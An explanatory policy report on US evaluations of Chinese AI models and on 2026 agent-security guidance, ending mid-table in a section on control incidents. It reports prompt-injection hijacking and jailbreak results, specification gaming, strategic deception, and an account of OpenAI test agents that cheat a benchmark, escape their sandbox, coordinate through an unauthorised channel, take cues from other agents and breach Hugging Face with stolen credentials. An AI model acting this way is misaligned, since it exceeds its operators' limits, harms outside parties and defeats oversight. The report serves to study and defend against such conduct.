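The US institute has publicly tested whether AI models repeat the Chinese government's political line, but not any other government's. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable than American ones, easier for attackers to misdirect, and more likely to repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The last finding concerns alignment, but the institute made it under the part of its remit on malign foreign influence, which covers only adversaries' systems.

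### Why the institute tested DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify the weights, the learned parameters that determine a model's output. As Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains, a company can then run the model without using the developer's app or online service. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

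The institute did the work partly because the president's AI Action Plan required it to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. It also argued that censorship and poor security in popular models could harm consumers, national security and the developers who build on those models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick put more emphasis on competition, saying the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

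Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The institute was advising buyers while its parent department was promoting American products. That is a good reason to check the institute's methods, but it doesn't mean its results are wrong.

### What the institute measured in September 2025

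The institute compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including some of its own private ones. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

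#### Agent hijacking

NIST had earlier run its hijacking tests on agents built on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The testers gave the agent an ordinary job and checked whether it also did a task that an attacker had planted in the material it read.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. NIST reported that, in a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out users' login credentials.

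*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that agents running the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none. An agent that can be hijacked this often is not safe to give access to a company's email, wherever its developer is based.

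#### Malicious requests

The institute also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests and the American models with 8 per cent.

This result matters less for open-weight models, because a criminal who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away instead of using a jailbreak. The institute acknowledged this in a later report and called such results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model. Hijacking tests don't have this limitation, because the company running the agent wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to remove the model's defences.

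#### Chinese state narratives

To measure political alignment, the institute asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It scored each answer by the share of relevant Communist Party talking points, taken from a list, that the answer agreed with. An answer that repeated one of four relevant points would score 25 per cent. In a typical example from DW, journalists asked DeepSeek's chatbot in Chinese whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, and it replied that Taiwan had always been an inseparable part of China.

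DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the absolute numbers were fairly low. Ticong reported that V3.1 scored 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. V3.1's score was therefore about four times as high as the American models' in Chinese, but only about twice as high in English.

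Other researchers found the same pattern. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with an OpenAI model on 1,200 questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and found substantially more propaganda in R1's answers. One weakness is that an OpenAI model did part of the scoring, although people also annotated answers. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to then.

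### Which tests the institute kept

The institute never published the full set of tests for a later Chinese model.

| Model and date of report | Capability | Hijacking | Malicious requests | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
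| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model, made by another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, as the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the September ones because the institute had expanded its set of questions. The same chart includes GPT-5, so the institute did run this test on an American model.

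By spring 2026 the institute was mainly measuring how far China was behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Statisticians choose the values that best fit the observed results, then convert θ to a scale on which 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

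The evaluation also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. In contrast, the institute had found in 2025 that GPT-5-mini did similar work to DeepSeek's best model for 35 per cent less.

Officials reportedly told the institute in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models, but it published two more on Chinese models in July. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, included a harder version of the earlier hijacking tests. Agents worked with invented emails, calendars and documents. The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the one that worked best against each model. They then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to the model.

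None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It resisted the tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, which testers presented without saying that the purpose was criminal.

The last report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint one with the British institute and appeared a week after Moonshot released the model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. The British institute had alignment and control teams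 by then, but the joint evaluation covered only cyber ability and safeguards, partly because of limits in how the testers could run the model.

The institute did not explain in any of these reports why it had stopped publishing results on state narratives.

### Whose aims the model serves

These tests measure three properties. Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. Tests of hijacking and malicious requests measure how well it resists attempts to misuse it. The narrative test measures the values it expresses when it can answer and nobody is attacking it.

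Suppose an importer in Ohio downloads Kimi K2 Thinking to help its staff prepare for meetings in Taipei. Someone asks in Chinese about Taiwan's legal status, and the model presents Beijing's position as settled fact. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because the model may well already contain the information that other governments disagree. Censored Chinese models sometimes correctly answer questions they usually deflect, which suggests that they have the information and have learned to suppress it. Better defences against hidden instructions would not help either, because there were no hidden instructions in this case.

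CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes the rules for Chinese developers, who must register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it to the public. They must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably includes the names of leaders and places such as Tibet. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered. A model that repeats the official line is doing roughly what its developer and the Chinese state want, but it is misaligned with an importer who did not ask for that.

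This makes the narrative test an alignment test, although the institute never described it as one. It checks for a difference between what the operator wants and what the model does, and any difference is attributed to someone else's aims. Alignment researchers check every model for the same difference, including when it reflects the developer's aims or nobody's.

The test is a limited measure of a model's values. It cannot show whether the developer deliberately trained a position into the model or the model absorbed it from Chinese newspapers. It also covers only what a model says, and a model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan may be no more likely than any other to delete an importer's files.

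### The choice of comparisons

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models with the refusals removed, called the September report "a political hit piece disguised as science". One complaint was that the institute had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama or Mistral. Hartford argued that developers of open models generally add fewer safety layers, so the institute may have attributed a weakness of open models to DeepSeek's Chinese origin.

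This is only partly fair, because the institute included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. But the headline figures are averages over American models, most of which were closed, so they don't show how much of the gap was due to open weights. The GLM-5.2 results are more helpful. Other open-weight Chinese models resisted hijacking less well than GLM-5.2, so neither a model's nationality nor the release of its weights fully determines how well it resists.

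MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* pointed out that xAI's Grok was not among the models tested, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that DeepSeek's new V3.2 was also missing. V3.2 had come out that same week, so its omission is understandable. The absence of Grok matters more, since including a weak American model would have narrowed the gap between the American models and DeepSeek's.

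Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, raised a more technical objection to the eight-month estimate for V4 Pro. They traced most of the gap to three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on those three, but at most seven behind on each of the other six. One of the three was private, and the institute had estimated V4 Pro's score on another from a subset of the tasks. Brand and Lambert noted that an index from the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

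The institute committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good defence against the charge of picking ones that favoured American models. Private tests are also harder for a developer to train for, so V4 Pro's low score on one of them may be more informative than its high scores on well-known public tests, but outsiders cannot check them. Still, an agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would probably not have reported that V4 Pro was cheap or that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking.

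### Downloaded weights and hosted services

People can use DeepSeek through the company's app, which sends every question to servers in China, or download the weights and run them on a computer that sends DeepSeek nothing. Hartford accused the institute of conflating the two by counting downloads as evidence of spreading risk while warning about national security. The criticism applies more to the institute's publicity than to its tests. The institute ran the weights itself, so the tests did not measure where users' data goes, and the results apply most directly to companies that also run the weights themselves.

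As Ticong noted, the narrative test found censorship even when the weights were run locally, without DeepSeek's online filters, so the censorship must be in the model itself. But results from local tests may not hold for people who use the app. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST warned that tests of the hosted versions could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

The difference also affects comparisons with American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the institute tested hijacking and safeguards on American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to the public, and on Chinese models without any, reasoning that each would then match what a customer gets. That is sensible for advising buyers, but the filters could account for some of the American models' advantage, so the figures are better evidence about the products than about how the underlying models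 behave.

### American models and the same questions

Hartford also objected that the institute "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". The institute did put the questions about Chinese narratives to American models, as a baseline, but it has published no matching list of US government talking points. It has a reason to start with Chinese models, since Chinese law requires their developers to satisfy a censor, but that is a weaker reason for never testing American models for US bias.

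American models are not a neutral baseline, even on Chinese narratives. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, described a Nature study which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Model Audit*, a comparison of commercial models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4, found the same difference in every model it covered. It asked each question in both languages and had a judge pick the answer more favourable to the leader or institution concerned. This measures the gap between languages, so it does not show that American models are as favourable to Beijing as DeepSeek's. But the gap shows that a model can express a government's views without its developer or operator wanting it to, which fits the definition of misalignment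 better than DeepSeek's obedience to Chinese law does.

### What an agent does when nobody prompts it

None of these tests would have caught the office agent that borrowed an administrator's password. An attacker writes the harmful instruction in the hijacking tests, and a user writes it in the tests of malicious requests. In the narrative test, the model only answers questions. In the capability tests, the institute tells the model to attack a network and measures how far it gets.

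Good results on the existing tests would not be very reassuring either. An agent can resist hijacking because it persists with the task its operator gave it, and the same persistence may lead it to look for a password when it is blocked. GLM-5.2's strong performance against public attacks is therefore no evidence about what it would do in that situation.

The remit does mention searching for backdoors, which would come closer to the problem. Hartford stressed that the September report contained no evidence of backdoors, and invited readers to run the weights and watch the network traffic themselves. That test would work for a chatbot with no tools, but it would not rule out a backdoor in an agent whose job requires email and internet access. None of the institute's four later reports describes a search for backdoors.

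The institute's study of cheating came closest to a published test of uninstructed behaviour. NIST searched records of agents attempting the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark for cases where an agent had found the answer online instead of solving the puzzle. It found four cases, all involving American models (three for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3), and none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Four cases are too few to rank the models, particularly as some had more attempts than others, and looking up an answer is a minor form of misbehaviour.

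## Misalignment in security standards for AI agents

In January 2026 the US institute listed misaligned objectives among the security risks of AI agents, although its published remit does not use the term. The list appeared in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where it asked the public for advice on building and running agents securely. Over the following months, American and allied security agencies described the same problem in their own technical documents. They mostly recommended precautions they already used against intruders.

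### The request for information

The institute focused on the risks of giving an AI model control of tools and set aside ordinary software flaws. Some of these risks come from attackers, who may use prompt injection, data poisoning or backdoors. But the institute also said that, without any attacker, "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity", for example if they "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of help requests might delete them all. The accompanying announcement, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, says more plainly that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

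Computer security staff traditionally try to protect three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. By using these, the institute avoided the argument about whether an AI system can have intent. If the office agent reads a password file it should not read, it has breached confidentiality, whatever its reasons. The drawback is that misalignment counts only when it damages one of the three properties, so a chatbot that merely flatters its users would not qualify.

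The institute also had a stronger legal basis for working on safety than its 2025 remit suggests. It cited an existing statute under which NIST, its parent agency, supports research into best practices for AI systems, including their "safety and robustness to adversarial attacks".

The rest of the request is mostly about attackers. Its summary lists hijacking, backdoors "and other exploits", while misaligned objectives appear only in the background section and in none of the questions. The institute gave resistance to prompt injection as its example of a control built into the model itself. It did ask how risks differ when a company uses an agent internally, where a misaligned model could do damage before release, but that question was not among the nine it asked busy respondents to answer first. One of the nine was about ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions, which would be useful whatever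 caused those actions.

MeriTalk described the request as part of the Trump administration's push to move NIST's AI work from existential risk to security practice. Misalignment was a central worry in the older work, so its inclusion in the request is a little surprising.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments. Respondents broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the greatest threat. Some cited attacks that beat existing defences more than 90 per cent of the time, and concluded that nobody should rely on a model to refuse. They wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Such a layer would also restrain a misaligned agent, though that was not the main reason for proposing it.

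A few respondents discussed cases with no attacker. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, cited research on models that resist being shut down. It argued that the public and businesses would adopt agents more readily once these deeper problems were addressed. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the government's existing definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Seven months later, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" to fill much the same gap.

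*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own review, published in May, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these discourage adoption. Commenters also thought the basic principles of cybersecurity still applied but needed adapting. Adapting them is a reasonable starting point for hijacking. It is less promising for misalignment because the principles mostly concern who may do what on a network, whereas the office agent looked for another person's password when its staff had never told it to.

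### Standards for agent identity

On 17 February, three weeks before comments closed, the institute launched a broader programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The stated aims are public confidence, wide adoption and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The announcement does not mention misalignment. The topic would most likely fit under the research pillar, since NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes a plan for security evaluations that consumers could use to compare products. A test of what agents do when a task is blocked would help with that comparison, but NIST has not committed to one.

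The most developed part of the programme concerns identity. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds demonstrations of security technology that companies can copy. In its proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), each agent would have its own identity instead of borrowing a person's login. A network could then distinguish agents from people, check that an agent is the one it appears to be, limit what it may do, and trace each action to the agent and to whoever delegated the task.

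Prompt injection is the only threat with its own set of questions in the paper, which never mentions misalignment but comes close twice. It asks how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It also asks how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to record that intent in a log that nobody can alter. Answering the question about intent well would require alignment research, because an agent's account of its own intent may be wrong.

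*Back to the Future*, a later NIST blog post by two of the same authors, goes further, warning that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or "find orphaned credentials to escalate privileges". The office agent did almost exactly this. The post attributes such behavior to an agent's "opportunistic nature" and treats it as a problem of managing passwords, advising companies to stop leaving credentials in configuration files and logs. That advice is sound, and any company could follow it immediately, but it doesn't explain why the agent goes looking for passwords.

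The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Progress has been slow since then. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments after the government renamed AI in September. NCCoE had published a summary of the responses but was not close to finishing the practice guide it hoped to produce.

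### The five-country guidance

CISA (2026) and five other agencies released the fullest of these documents on 1 May. The others were the NSA and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege risks.** An agent has more access than its job needs, or someone impersonates it.
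- **Design and configuration risks.** For example, a system checks an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour risks.** An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable.
- **Structural risks.** Errors and attacks spread among connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability risks.** Nobody can work out which component caused an action, or why.

The signals intelligence agencies classed misalignment as a behaviour risk. Under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", they described an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. They also warned of "strategic deception", in which an agent misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down or conceals security flaws it has found. In an earlier passage, they noted that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

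Their longer illustration of behaviour risks, however, describes misuse made possible by careless permissions. A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent obeys. The agencies also used the phrase "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has compromised, whereas in AI safety it usually means agents acting against their operators' wishes. A security manager who skimmed the headings and examples could easily conclude that every serious problem with agents starts with an attacker.

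In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the misalignment category to a real case. Australia's ABC News had reported that an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, altered the booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo it. No attacker was involved. The directorate published a notice the next day calling this an example of specification gaming. The stakes were trivial, but a national cyber agency had treated an AI's uninstructed action as part of its job without waiting for new powers or a new mandate.

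It advised users to give agents only low-risk tasks and approve the agents' actions, and businesses to look for security flaws in their websites. It gave no advice to the company that trained the model.

### What the measures do about a misaligned agent

The guidance contains well over a hundred recommendations. The main ones differ in how much they depend on there being an outside attacker.

| Measure | Against an outside attacker | Against a misaligned agent |
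|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach | Limits damage equally well, unless the agent finds other credentials |
| Short-lived credentials | Make a stolen key useless within minutes or hours | Help if the agent finds an old key, but not if it can request a new one |
| Proof of identity and of unmodified code | Exposes impostors and tampering | Little use, since the agent is genuine |
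| Filters for hidden instructions | Block some hijacking attempts | No use, since there is no hidden instruction |
| Logs the agent cannot edit | Help to trace the intruder | Help to reconstruct what the agent did |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Can stop a hijacked agent | Can stop the action, if the person understands the request |

Least privilege is the best of these for misalignment because applying it doesn't require knowing why an agent misbehaves. The agencies would also forbid agents to change their own permissions. Least privilege is hard to apply well, as Booth and colleagues recognised, because people buy agents partly to handle jobs they haven't planned in detail. An administrator who sets the limits too tightly will get complaints that the agent is useless, and may well loosen the limits.

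Short-lived credentials mainly defend against theft. The guidance recommends access that expires when a job is finished, instead of passwords and keys that last for years. If the administrator's password in the office had worked this way, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But a misaligned agent often does its damage during the job, using access that is still valid. The identity checks offer even less protection against misalignment. The agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code", and a misaligned agent would pass because it is running exactly what the developer shipped.

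Logging can shorten an incident, but it does not prevent the first harmful action. The agencies recommended keeping logs where agents cannot write to them, and monitoring an agent's internal reasoning and tool use as well as its output. To address misalignment directly, they suggested flagging differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, and comparing its current goals with an approved list. Both measures assume that someone can read the agent's real goals from its records, which Mythos 5's references to "personas" would have made difficult.

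Human approval is easy to overrate because it seems the most reassuring measure. The agencies said that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as sending network traffic outside the organisation or deleting important records. NIST's blog post warned of "consent fatigue". Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login prompts until they tap "approve", and an agent that asks permission all day could unintentionally have the same effect. Approval also depends on the request being accurate, and even an accurate request may tell the person too little. For example, "Allow the agent to finish installing updates?" would truthfully describe what the office agent wanted to do.

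The measures in the table change what an agent can reach, how long its access lasts and who finds out what it did, but none of them makes the model better aligned. An agent's tendency to look for a way round an obstacle comes mainly from training, which the company using the agent normally cannot alter. Suppose the office follows all this advice, and its agent tries the password file, fails and stops. The office is safer, but the same attempt succeeds at another customer that uses the same model with looser permissions. If the office sent the developer a record of blocked attempts, it could help the developer retrain the model.

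The guidance does include a few recommendations that affect the model itself. The agencies told developers to detect specification gaming through adversarial testing and reward modelling, in which a second model scores behaviour during training. They also suggested training agents in simulated environments where mistakes do no harm, and using interpretability tools to explain decisions. Done well, these steps could improve alignment. But each suggestion is only a line or two long and gives no method or standard that a model has to meet. A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, a danger the agencies themselves had pointed out.

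Their most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This would reduce the harm from misalignment more than any of the technical controls, but it is also the advice companies are least likely to follow. Agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the opening of the same document.

### What voluntary guidance can change

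CISA published the May document as advice, not as a binding directive, and NIST's guidelines for agents are also to be voluntary.

Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that such frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". A court deciding whether a company was negligent may compare its conduct with a published NIST standard. Government buyers can copy the standard into contracts, and insurers can ask about it before setting premiums. Law firms have been telling clients something similar. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advised organisations to anticipate rising compliance expectations and to keep "defensible records of risk mitigation". Pillsbury (2026) suggested that the NIST work could influence procurement rules and supervisors' decisions. These are all predictions, and the law firms sell compliance advice, but older security standards have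 spread in this way.

The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging about how quickly organisations adopt security guidance. In July, less than three months after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the guidance, nobody at the UK AI Security Institute was watching live when Mythos 5 attacked third parties during a cyber test. The institute had some reason to depart from general advice, because an AI agent needs more freedom in a hacking test than as an office assistant. But as a government body with specialist staff and close links to the centre, it also seemed well placed to follow that advice.

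If the guidance becomes mandatory, most of the requirements will apply to the organisations that use agents. An insurer can check whether a company's agent has its own login, whether that login expires and who approves large payments. Security firms already sell products for these controls, and several urged NIST to build its standards around their own approach to identity. But insurers have no agreed test for whether the underlying model would look for someone else's password, and NIST has not announced plans to write one.

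## The 2026 containment failures and the US guidance on control incidents

Most security guidance for agents is written for the organisations that use them, but the most serious failure of 2026 happened inside a company that builds them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute soon reported similar incidents, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By the end of October, American security agencies had defined a type of incident that an AI system causes without instructions, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump.

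### From a missing file to another company's servers

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused a smaller part. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but could install software through a shared internal service.

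The agents had started misusing that service during training, two months earlier. The account in OpenAI's technical report starts on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the service and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a different file left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they read in the notes.

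Staff missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use, and responders then found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the people leading the response did not realise how important the message board was. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

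The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some of the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They found 14 users' login credentials exposed on the internet, shared them, and combined them with previously unknown security flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a group of research machines.

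None of this could have improved the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Some had read about the test online and believed that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer, though OpenAI's version did not.

### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know at the time who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

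OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity inside the company's own network on 19 July. Investigators linked it to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This gave OpenAI too much credit, because its alarm came three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently had not known that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it.

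The known damage was small compared with the access the agents had gained. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently related to the test, a database, and some code. Hugging Face found no sign that users had received altered software. The agents had also used accounts on four other online services, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

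The damage may have been limited mainly because the agents were looking for test answers. Agents with the same access but a different task might have had a reason to tamper with files that other developers download.

### Human failure and misaligned models

Some commentators blamed people. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) argued that the models were trying to pass a test, a goal their owners had set, and that OpenAI had supplied the tools, switched off the safeguards and failed to constrain the behaviour it had prompted.

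OpenAI's later experiments partly support this. A model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

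But the same records show agents recognising that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal as a reason to continue. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few agents in much the same position saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. OpenAI had set the goal but had not asked for these methods.

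OpenAI attributed the behaviour to four patterns of misalignment: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating through unauthorised channels, and adopting goals from other agents. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, so training may have reinforced them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said models were now capable enough that loss-of-control incidents were possible.

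OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and monitoring, and told staff to pause an activity after any of the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Better sandboxes and monitoring would be enough if the failure was purely human, but OpenAI also changed its training to reward models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it collected more evidence that its models were aligned.

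### What counts as a control incident

In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices*, the US guidance on control incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the guidance focuses particularly on models that companies have not yet released and those with reduced safeguards.

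This covers a gap in the president's June order. The order's 30-day pre-release review might never have begun for OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

A control incident involves significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's limits or oversight. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so the office agent's use of an administrator's password could qualify even though nobody had told the agent not to use passwords.

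A control incident does not require harm to an outsider, so OpenAI arguably had one by 26 May, when its agents evaded the restriction on internet access. The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The failed attempt to get online on 8 May is a plausible example.

"Uninstructed" excludes anything an operator or adversary directed, including through hidden text or a planted backdoor. Of the four possible causes of the stolen credentials, only the agent copying them on its own initiative would count as uninstructed.

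The "GO" message is harder to classify because the agent that obeyed it was following an instruction from another agent in the same set of tests. Investigators who treated each agent separately might call the agent that obeyed hijacked. But the definition allows for "one or more" agents, and it makes more sense to treat the whole group as the cause, since no person told the group to attack Hugging Face.

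#### Source and target

The agencies also distinguished control incidents, in which an AI system is the *source*, from cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system or the information in it is the *target*. A single event can be both. In July, OpenAI's agents were the source of a control incident, and the systems of both Hugging Face and OpenAI were targets of cybersecurity incidents. The credential theft would be a cybersecurity incident whatever its cause, but a control incident only if nobody had ordered it.

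A control incident does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders without permission or operate physical machinery in unauthorised ways. The definition therefore covers more than the institute's January request for advice on agent security, which included misaligned objectives only where they threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information.

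The distinction between a crime and a control incident is useful, but the victim may not be able to apply it. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whether a criminal had sent the agent. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs and the agents' written reasoning, so an American agency trying to classify the attack would have depended on OpenAI to come forward.

### The five stages

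The agencies based their ten voluntary practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and grouped them into five stages. The practices apply closely to what went wrong at OpenAI.

| Stage | What the practices ask for | What happened at OpenAI |
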